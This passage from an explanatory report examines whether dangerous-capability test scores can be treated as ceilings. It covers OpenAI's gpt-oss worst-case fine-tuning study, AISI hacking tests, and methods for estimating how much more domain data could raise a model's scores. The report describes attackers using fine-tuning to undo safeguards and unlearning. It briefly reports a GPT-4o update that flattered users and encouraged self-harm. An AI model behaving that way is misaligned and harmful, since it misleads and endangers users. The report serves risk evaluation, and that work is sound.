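where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance on a single attempt, and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. A crossword solver with p at 5% would then need about 27 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success. With α at 0.5, the solver would need about 730.

For the professional puzzles, OpenAI's fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on their own computers, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

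Most of the failures had little to do with computer security. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI described these as failures of general *agentic ability*, the ability to carry out a long task independently with tools. The model had already been trained extensively for this, so OpenAI was not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

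### Did halving the biology data matter?

The study also contains some rare evidence about domain share in a leading lab's own models. When pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI *downsampled* several biology-related datasets, using about half as much of each. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI gave both models the same training against refusals and compared their biology scores, expecting o4-mini to do better.

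The biology performance of gpt-oss was in line with its general ability. OpenAI infers that reducing the biology data brought no easy safety benefit, and that attackers might not quickly gain much by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology.

The inference is weak because these are two different models. The gap between their biology scores combines the effect of the data with the effect of everything else that differs between them:

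gap = effect of downsampling + effect of all other differences.

A gap near zero could mean that the thinner biology data and the other differences between the models both have small effects, or that their effects cancel. Without a browser, gpt-oss answered 16.8% of one set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. But OpenAI also reports that gpt-oss did much better than o4-mini in realistic conversations about health. Strength in a related subject like medicine could hide a loss from the thinner biology data, while poor factual recall could exaggerate one. Only an ablation on a single model could separate the two effects.

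Halving is also a small change. In the BLOOM results, each doubling of the relevant documents added only about 3 points. OpenAI notes that some of its tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. Only some of the biology datasets shrank, so the total amount of biology text may have fallen by less than half. If OpenAI made fewer passes through a dataset instead of dropping documents, the model would still have seen every fact in it.

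The additive beekeeping curve shows that a twofold change can reveal little. Halving the share of beekeeping text from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the loss by only 0.03, while raising it from 0.05% to 5% lowers the loss by 0.48.

Besides downsampling general biology, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, with filters it had developed for GPT-4o, an earlier model. The comparison with o4-mini was designed to test the downsampling and can't show the effect of restoring the filtered documents. Restoring text that is almost absent from the training data could have a larger effect than doubling text that is already plentiful.

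OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that pretraining on the filtered documents "could provide further gains over incremental RL", meaning the reinforcement learning it had tried. Recovery experiments on filtered models make this fairly plausible, though the text models in them were much smaller than gpt-oss. OpenAI was also unusually well placed to test it, because it presumably still had the documents its filter removed, whereas an attacker would have to find them.

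### What METR reviewed

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang did too. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. In total, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers.

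Some of the changes directly affect the estimate of headroom. METR paid particular attention to the test on published laboratory procedures, because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An early version of that test had inflated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training examples that more closely resembled the test, which made fine-tuning more likely to raise the score.

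OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many more points gpt-oss would have needed to gain to reach High, which makes an estimate of headroom much less useful for a release decision.

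OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow by considering only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, which made a large pretraining experiment unlikely. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR says that this approval didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

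OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights. The start-up might have no harmful purpose, but a poorly funded attacker could start from its improved model without paying for the retraining. That attacker's headroom would then depend on what others had already spent, which a single attacker's budget leaves out.

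A later paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), assumes an attacker who can fine-tune a biological model on public data or extract information from its internal activations. Fine-tuning on new data comes closer than OpenAI's method to testing what missing data would add.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) assesses a coding model for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, the same areas OpenAI chose for gpt-oss.

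### Growth from general ability

If weak agentic ability held gpt-oss back at hacking, models with stronger agentic ability should do much better, even without much more hacking data. Later results are broadly consistent with this. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built for testing. According to gentic.news, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI could not say at the time whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

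By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

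A typical run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, only 16 months earlier, neither o3 nor the fine-tuned gpt-oss could solve OpenAI's much simpler networks.

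How the models succeeded also suggests general ability. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier test networks. These behaviors are nearly the opposite of the failures OpenAI described in gpt-oss. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and set new records in software engineering and computer use. More hacking data alone would be unlikely to produce gains in so many subjects.

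But the newer models may also have had far more training on security tasks, and no public experiment separates the two. Write S(g, d) for the hacking score of a model with general ability g and specialist training d. OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment measured

S(g, d′) − S(g, d),

the effect of more specialist training with general ability nearly fixed, and found it to be small. Comparing gpt-oss with GPT-6 Astra would give

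S(g′, d″) − S(g, d),

where both have changed and d″ is unknown. The large improvement since 2025 came in new models, not in modified versions of gpt-oss, so it doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong.

The two sources of growth can still depend on each other. Suppose a model must manage a simulated apiary for a year, and it succeeds only if it knows enough about bees and carries out a long series of actions without losing track. Suppose also that its chances of meeting these two conditions are independent.

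| Chance of carrying out the actions | Success with 60% chance of knowing enough | Success with 90% chance of knowing enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 54% | 81% |

Better knowledge of bees adds 1.5 points for the weak agent and 27 for the strong one. An evaluator who tested only the weak agent would conclude that adding beekeeping data barely helps. OpenAI could have found only a small effect in cyber for the same reason, since the model it trained often failed before specialist knowledge could make a difference.

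This matters for open-weight models because people can improve how a model carries out tasks after its release. OpenAI used fairly simple software to run gpt-oss as an agent, and it cites research in which agents performed better when their software tracked progress and delegated work to other agents. With better software, the same hacking data might improve gpt-oss more than it did in August 2025.

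## Can evaluators estimate headroom without training a frontier model?

Evaluators can estimate headroom without training a frontier model, but the result is usually a range tens of points wide. They can train small models on different amounts of text about the subject, fine-tune the target model on increasing amounts of that text, compare the subject with harmless subjects whose scarcity is known, or compare models that a developer trained with and without a filter. Each method tends to err in a particular direction.

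| Method | What the evaluator needs | Main assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models at several domain shares | Subject text and computing power for hundreds of small runs | Large models respond to domain share as small ones do | Too low |
| Fine-tuning the target model | Permission to train the model, and subject text | Text adds as much late in training as early | Too low, unless the text resembles the test |
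| Trend across harmless subjects | Scores and domain shares for many subjects | Rare subjects are no harder than common ones | Too high |
| Filtered and unfiltered models | Both models, which usually only the developer has | The unfiltered data held most of the useful text | Too low |

Some of these methods predict a change in loss, so the evaluator also has to convert loss into a test score.

### From loss to a test score

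Loss usually falls smoothly as training improves, while a test score can stay at chance for a long time and then rise quickly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how multiple-choice scoring makes a smooth trend hard to see. Scoring starts from the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it). The scorer converts this to a probability, rescales it so that the probabilities of the listed options sum to 1, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

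On one science exam, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The rescaled figure also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change as a model improves.

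Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a beekeeping question a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong answer 2%. After more training, these rise to 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 4.6 to 3.2, but the model still gets the question wrong. If the correct answer then reaches 6%, the model gets the question right, although the loss has only fallen to 2.8. Performance on tasks with many steps can change even more abruptly. If a task has ten independent steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 70% to 95% raises its completion rate from 3% to 60%.

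Researchers therefore often track the average loss on the correct answers,

ℓ = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct answer to question i),

which can show improvement while the score is still at chance. They then fit an S-shaped curve from this loss to the score S:

S = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(κ(ℓ − m))),

where c is the score from guessing, m is the loss at the middle of the curve and κ is its steepness.

The fit is often poor. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found that such a curve explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for only 15 of 24 psychological experiments, even after the researchers adjusted the prompts to help. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), predicting MMLU scores from the loss on correct answers gave a typical error of about 18 points. Using the average loss over all tokens of ordinary text reduced this to about 15, and giving more weight to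 the tokens most relevant to the skill reduced it to about 4. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also argues that average loss and a logistic curve are too rigid, and instead predicts scores from the losses on individual tokens.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend with loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend or change its shape.

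It is possible to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from training compute C with

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the score after a correction for guessing. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used in the fit, the average error was 2.0 points across twelve tests, though it was 5.6 on school mathematics. They argue that predicting the loss first and then the score compounds the errors of both steps. But their law assumes a fixed data mixture, so it can't predict the effect of adding text on one subject.

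Changes in the data mixture are a problem for loss-based predictions too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, but they stress that this holds only if the training data stays the same. Estimating headroom means predicting what happens when the data changes. An evaluator should therefore measure the loss on correct answers in the hazardous subject, and fit the curve to models trained on different amounts of text about that subject.

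### Small models at several domain shares

This method takes the subject's text, a supply of general text and a test that small models can make some progress on. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose several model sizes and at least five domain shares, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
2. Cut the subject's text so that each small run repeats it as often as the full-sized run would, which avoids the repetition mismatch that Zhou and colleagues described.
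3. Train the models, tuning each size separately, and measure the loss on correct answers.
4. Fit that loss to the share and the model size, then extrapolate to the target model.
5. Convert the predicted loss into a score.

Tuning small models takes many runs because they are unusually sensitive to training settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. With only four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. An evaluator who tries too few combinations could therefore mistake bad tuning for scarce data. The search is still practical, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

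Even well-tuned models become a poor guide when the extrapolation is long. When the researchers fitted the same law to several independent samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data but predicted very different final losses. Going from 34 million parameters to 100 billion is a roughly 3,000-fold increase, compared with about eightfold in their test.

Realistic domain shares are also hard to reproduce. A share of 0.001% in a run of 2 billion tokens is only 20,000 tokens. The evaluator has to use larger shares and extrapolate down to the real one, where exponential and power-law curves can give very different estimates.

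The estimate will probably be too low, because a small model may learn nothing about a subject from a share of the training data that is enough for a larger model, as Gu and colleagues found. A power law fitted to the results could still give an estimate that is too high if the subject is almost absent from the target model's data.

### Fine-tuning the target model on growing amounts of data

An evaluator who can train the target model doesn't have to extrapolate to a larger one. The evaluator makes nested sets of text about the subject, each twice the size of the last, and trains a fresh copy of the model on each until the loss on unseen text stops falling. Repeating this with harmless text in the same format shows how much of the gain comes from learning the format or refusing less. The evaluator subtracts that part, plots the score against the amount of text, and extends the curve to the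 amount the actor could obtain.

The best-known precedent had a different aim. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to predict when future models would begin to beat chance on a task that current models failed. They noticed that fine-tuning allowed weaker models to beat chance, and that more fine-tuning data allowed still weaker ones to do so. They described this with

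S = A max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss below which the model beats chance. A, B, C, k and α are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted this to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. The predictions worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only about twice ahead for the other two tests. The jump on MMLU also appeared in the probability of the correct answer, so it was not just a product of right-or-wrong marking.

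The same formula can in principle estimate headroom if the evaluator holds L fixed and increases D. However, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of each task, which are closer to test practice than to new text on a subject. They also say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up real learning or brings out skill the model already has. If it mostly brings out existing skill, the gains will soon run out and a curve fitted to the early gains will overestimate growth. Some gains are also trivial, since a model can score 2.6% on the school mathematics test by always giving the most common answer in the training examples.

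One of their tests is closer to the headroom question. It compared two series of open models that differed only in their pretraining data, and the method correctly predicted which series would begin to beat chance on MMLU sooner. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between broad collections of text.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, replace the fine-tuning with hints. They show each model part of a worked solution, so that even weak models answer some questions, and fit

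S = max(F, B + (A − B) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the size of the hint, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Setting H to zero predicts the score of a larger model without help. Across several model families and three difficult tests, the median error fell from 21 points for an ordinary curve to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

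The method is sensitive to chance differences between training runs. One version blends in a stronger model's predictions instead of showing a solution. Its average error was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes, and 10.2 points with only one run at each size.

An evaluator could estimate headroom by replacing C with the logarithm of the amount of text on a subject, and by using hints to measure models that still score at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this, and they leave safety evaluations to future work. Their method also needs a correct worked solution to every question, and writing these for a hazardous subject could create the material that the evaluator wants to keep out of circulation.

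Fine-tuning will usually underestimate headroom, because specialist data tends to improve a skill somewhat more when it is also included in pretraining, and because an actor may have better training text than the evaluator. Fine-tuning on text that closely resembles the test raises the estimate.

### Comparing the subject with harmless ones

The least demanding method requires no training. The evaluator collects a model's scores on a few dozen harmless subjects, estimates each subject's domain share, and fits a trend of score against the logarithm of the share. The headroom is the trend's predicted score at the share the actor could reach minus its predicted score at the current share.

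The difficulty is that a low score has several possible causes. For subject i, write

Sᵢ = a + b log fᵢ − dᵢ − tᵢ + noise,

where fᵢ is the domain share, dᵢ is the number of points lost because the subject is hard, tᵢ is the number lost because the test is hard, and a and b are constants. The evaluator sees only the score and perhaps a rough estimate of the share. A score 10 points below average could therefore mean scarce text, a difficult subject or a harsh set of questions, and only scarce text implies that more data would help much. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help.

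Differences in difficulty between subjects can also distort the trend. Suppose tenfold more text on a subject adds 6 points to a model's score, but rarer subjects tend to be harder, and the extra difficulty lowers the score by 4 points for each tenfold fall in a subject's share of the training data. The fitted trend will be 10 points for each tenfold change. For a hundredfold increase in text, the evaluator would predict a gain of 20 points when the true gain was 12.

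Smith and colleagues reduced one source of confusion by using the same task for every topic. They asked each model for ten scholarly references and checked them automatically. Topics ranged from broad, with millions of published works, to narrow, with fewer than 50. But narrow topics have far fewer correct references, so the task probably gets harder as topics get narrower. The researchers acknowledge a related ambiguity, since a larger literature can mean more distinct facts as well as more repetition of each one.

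Several checks can help to separate the causes.

| Check | If text is scarce | If the subject is hard | If the test is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the relevant passage | Large gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| Give people the same passage | They do well | They struggle | They struggle |
| Use a different test of the subject | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score rises |
| Train the model on more subject text | Large gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |

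No single row is conclusive. A passage can answer a factual question outright but may help little with one that needs judgment, whatever caused the low score. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the human check suggested that low scores came from scarce training data rather than difficult questions.

Comparing models on the same questions removes most of the difficulty problem. If two models have similar general ability but saw different amounts of text on beekeeping, the difficulty of the subject and the test cancels out:

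S₁ − S₂ ≈ b (log f₁ − log f₂).

Evaluators could also compare a model's answers across languages, because the same fact can be common in one language and rare in another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recalled more frequent facts more reliably in each language it studied. Asking the same questions in several languages would vary how frequent the facts are without changing the facts themselves, though evaluators would have to allow for a model's weaker command of some languages.

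A low score can also come from a fault in training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on a reasoning test fell by almost half, to 25.1%, after continued pretraining. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had ignored errors in predicting the marker that ends a text. Correcting this raised the score to 66.4% with the same data.

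In their other case, the data was the problem. They sorted the mathematics questions the model failed by the operations needed to solve them, then added practice on the combinations of operations it handled worst. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 6.7% to 26.7% on one set of competition problems and from 0% to 26.7% on another. Sorting failures this way can show whether a low score reflects missing knowledge, weak reasoning or a problem with the answer format.

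### Estimating domain share when the data is secret

Comparing subjects requires their domain shares, which many developers don't publish. Evaluators can instead count relevant documents in a public collection. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated counts for GPT-3, whose training data was secret, by scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages. The ranking of facts by frequency was very similar across five public collections, with pairwise correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

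The actual amounts can differ several-fold even when the rankings agree, and a developer may have upsampled the subject or filtered it out. Counting published works, as Smith and colleagues did, has the same weakness and also includes papers that never entered the training data.

Other methods try to recover the mixture from the model. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) prompts a model with random tokens and uses a classifier to sort the text it produces by source. The proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) instead infers the proportions by inverting a data-mixing law. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes a method that needs only samples from each candidate source and the model's tokenizer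 (the program that splits text into tokens). It recovers the mixture used to train the tokenizer, which can differ from the mixture used to train the model.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, also classify generated text but correct for the classifier's mistakes. They first measure how often it confuses each category with every other and record the results in a matrix C. If p̄ is the classifier's average output on the generated text, the true proportions π should satisfy

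p̄ ≈ Cᵀ π,

which they solve for π. They score the result by its overlap with the published mixture, where 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was 79–95% for models with six broad categories of data, 62–66% for 17 narrower ones, and 30% for 87 programming languages.

Even a good overall match can hide very large errors in small shares. The overlap for Olmo 3 was 86%, with these estimates:

| Source | True share | Estimated share |
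|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.88% | 75.37% |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| GitHub | 7.06% | 12.38% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.60% | 0.40% |
| ArXiv | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |

The estimate for Wikipedia is about 200 times too high, while the one for ArXiv, an archive of scientific papers, is nine times too low. In another test, Luo and colleagues trained small models on known amounts of toxic text and estimated 7.9% when the true share was 5%, and 22.7% when it was 20%. An error of two or three percentage points is tolerable when the true share is 20%, but it makes the estimate useless for a subject that makes up 0.01% of the training data.

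Generating more text would not solve this. If beekeeping's share were 0.001%, 100,000 generated documents would include about one on beekeeping. A classifier that mislabelled 0.1% of the other documents would add about 100 false positives. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also change what a finished model writes, so its output is a less reliable guide to the pretraining data.

Counting documents in public collections is therefore the better choice for a narrow subject. It seems reasonable to allow for at least a threefold error in either direction, and an undisclosed filter could make the true share far smaller than the estimate.

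### Comparing filtered and unfiltered models

A developer that has trained models both with and without a filter can estimate headroom without knowing the subject's share. It tests both models under the same conditions and subtracts the filtered model's score from the unfiltered model's. To allow for differences in general ability, it can also subtract the gap on unrelated subjects:

gap = (S_unfiltered − S_filtered) on the subject − (S_unfiltered − S_filtered) on other subjects.

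For the stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the gap in multiple-choice biology is 7.6 points. Subtracting the 1.7-point gap on MMLU, which represents the other subjects, gives an adjusted gap of 5.9 points. MMLU contains some biology questions, so the adjustment may remove a little of the effect it is meant to isolate.

The gap between the two models isolates the effect of the filtered-out text only if the models differ in nothing else. It will probably underestimate headroom for a well-resourced actor, who could add text that was in neither model's training data, unless the developer also fine-tunes the unfiltered model on such text. It may overestimate headroom for an actor who can't obtain the filtered-out text.

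If the developer has no full-sized pair, it could train a small one. The effect of filtering grew with model size in the medical and protein experiments, so a small pair would again tend to underestimate the gap. The method doesn't apply without a filter.

### A worked estimate for beekeeping

Suppose a beekeepers' association wants to improve an open-weight model that was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model scores 40% on a beekeeping exam of 400 four-option questions. The association has an archive of 300 million tokens and can afford continued pretraining. The numbers in this example are invented, except the values for repeated text, which come from Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

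The evaluator first estimates how much beekeeping text the model has already seen. Counts in public collections suggest 0.001% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, but the true figure could be between 30 million and 300 million.

The next step is to work out how much the archive would add. Four passes through 300 million tokens are worth about 3.7 times that amount, or 1.1 billion new tokens. If half the archive duplicates text that the model has already seen, the figure is about 0.55 billion. If mixing in general text makes eight passes useful, it is about 2.0 billion. On the best guess, the model's total beekeeping text grows by a factor of

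(0.1 + 1.1) / 0.1 = 12,

which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.08.

Results from small models trained on different shares of domain text suggest that ten times as much of that text lowers the loss on correct answers by 0.30, with a range of 0.20 to 0.40. The expected fall is 0.30 × 1.08 = 0.32.

To convert this to a score, the evaluator removes the effect of guessing. A score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, which has log-odds of ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. A curve fitted to exams on other crafts has a steepness κ of 4, with a range of 3 to 5. The log-odds therefore rise by 4 × 0.32 = 1.30, to −0.09, which corresponds to 0.48. Adding guessing back gives

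0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.61.

The best estimate is a score of 61%, or 21 points of headroom. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their best guesses.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping text already seen | 100 million tokens | 300 million to 30 million | 52–72% |
| Fall in loss from tenfold more text | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 53–69% |
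| Steepness of the score curve | 4 | 3 to 5 | 55–67% |
| Value of the archive in new tokens | 1.1 billion | 0.55 to 2.0 billion | 55–66% |

If the errors are independent, the evaluator can combine them by squaring each difference from 61%, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives a final score between 46% and 77%, or headroom of 6 to 37 points.

Uncertainty about how much text the model has already seen widens the interval most. If the evaluator knew this amount only to within a factor of ten, that uncertainty alone would allow any score from 45% to 81%. The same archive would improve a model trained on little text about bees much more than one trained on a lot.

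A short training run can narrow the interval. Suppose the loss on correct answers falls by 0.30 for each tenfold increase in the relevant tokens a model has seen. The evaluator trains the model once on 100 million tokens from the archive, all new to it, and the loss falls by 0.09. That is the fall expected if the model had already seen 100 million tokens. The fall would have been about 0.19 if it had seen 30 million, and about 0.04 if it had seen 300 million.

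The same fall of 0.09 could come from a steeper or shallower response if the model had already seen a different number of tokens. If the steepness is between 0.20 and 0.40, that number must be between about 55 million and 147 million. A higher token count now goes with a stronger response to new text, so errors in the two estimates largely offset each other. Together, these errors allow scores of 56% to 64%, and the full interval shrinks to about 51% to 70%, or 11 to 30 points of headroom.

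This narrower interval assumes that the evaluator measured the fall in loss exactly and that the model learns as much per token late in training as it does early on. It also leaves out about 5 points of sampling error in the exam score. A threshold at some larger amount of text would be a more serious problem, because neither the short run nor the fitted curves would reveal it.

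## When is it safe to treat the current score as a ceiling?

It is safe to treat a model's current score as a ceiling if nobody likely to misuse the model can train it. Ordinary users of a closed model can't, for example. If likely misusers can train the model, as anyone who downloads open weights can, the gap between its score and the danger level has to be larger than any possible gain from training. Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge whether it is.

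### From a low score to low risk

The argument that a low score means low risk has four premises:

1. The model scores below the level at which it would be dangerous.
2. The test brought out everything the model can do.
3. The test tracks the hazardous skill, so a model below the danger level could not help an attacker much.
4. Nobody who matters can turn the model into one that scores above the danger level.

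The last premise is the ceiling assumption. Evaluators put most of their effort into the other premises, by removing refusals, improving prompts and writing more realistic tests. This work makes the score a better measure of the current model, but even a perfect test would not show what the model could do if it were trained on different data.

Write T for the danger level. The argument then requires, for every actor a who might misuse the model,

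S(M) + H(M; a, D, b) < T.

In its strict form, the ceiling assumption sets H to zero. The argument can manage with something weaker, namely that headroom is smaller than the safety margin:

H(M; a, D, b) < T − S(M).

Suppose the beekeeping exam stood in for a dangerous skill, with a danger level of 75%. The beekeepers' model scored 40%, 35 points below that level. The first estimate of its headroom, 6 to 37 points, would not quite rule out reaching the danger level, but the estimate after a short training run, 11 to 30 points, would. If the danger level were 60%, the model would be 20 points below it with a best estimate of 21 points of headroom, so the low score would not be reassuring. Neither range is a hard limit, because a learning threshold could produce a larger jump.

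### Which actors can raise the domain share?

| Actor | Can they change the training data? | Is the tested score a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | No | Yes, if the tests included good documents and tools and the weights stay secret |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Within the provider's limits | Only if the provider has tested what those limits allow |
| Holder of open weights | Yes | No, so the margin must exceed the headroom |
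| Developer's next training run | Yes, at every stage | No, so the new model needs its own tests |
| Rival developer | Yes, in its own models | No |

Users of a closed model have no capability headroom, because they can't change the model's parameters. They can put documents in the prompt, which can substitute for some training, so evaluators need to test the model with documents and tools as good as theirs. The weights must also stay secret, because a thief could do anything that a holder of open weights can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of models that could help with known biological or chemical weapons make a strong argument about stolen weights as well as ordinary use.

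Mistakes about closed models are also easier to correct. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not recall and people were downloading more than three million times a month.

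Customers of a fine-tuning service upload examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them and hosts it. Because the developer limits the data and the training method, it can test the strongest model a customer could make. This is probably the easiest kind of headroom to measure.

A cap on uploads limits how much a score can rise much more effectively when the model has already seen a lot of text on the subject. Suppose the beekeeping model scored 40% after seeing about 100 million tokens on beekeeping, and a customer can upload 10 million more. With the same invented constants as before, the upload would raise the score by less than one point. If the model had scored 40% after seeing only one million tokens, the same upload would increase its beekeeping text elevenfold and raise the score by about 20 points. A developer that filters a subject out of pretraining therefore needs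 a tighter cap on that subject or must screen uploads. Screening is imperfect because text on related, harmless subjects can also teach part of the skill.

The current score is not a safe ceiling for people who hold a model's open weights, because they can use any data and method they can afford. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that, with enough data, fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this harder. Some defences add very little difficulty. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

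A low score can still justify an open release if it is so far below the dangerous level that even the strongest plausible attacker couldn't close the gap. But the release is permanent, and an attacker's budget will buy more training each year as computing gets cheaper. Other people may also publish better training text or improved versions of the model. The estimate therefore needs to cover what attackers could do several years after the release, which makes it much less certain.

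The developer's next training run can change a subject's share of the training data by accident. The developer might license a collection of journals, relax a quality filter, or add scientific text in mid-training to raise scores on science exams. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how particular features of a dataset lead to new capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

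The old score is no guide to the new model, but this does little harm if the developer tests the new model before anyone uses it. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. By September 1 it had run more tests, and it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. Scores from earlier models would have been a poor basis for deciding how to release it.

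A rival developer chooses its own training data, so one company's low score doesn't show what a rival could build. This matters mostly to governments. If every leading model scores badly on a subject, the reason may be that nobody has yet trained one on the right text, but officials might conclude that the skill is beyond current technology. A rival can also pick up skills without the original text by training on another company's outputs, which is known as *distillation*.

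Releasing a model can also add less risk if a freely available rival already has the dangerous skill, because an attacker would gain little by retraining the weaker model. This doesn't make the weaker model's score a ceiling. Anthropic allows such comparisons in its risk assessments but commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

### What the safety frameworks require

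The leading developers publish frameworks that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. By late 2026 the main ones were version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July; version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin reported in August that a new version was under way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

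The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out what such frameworks should contain. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that relates its practices to the code and to California law.

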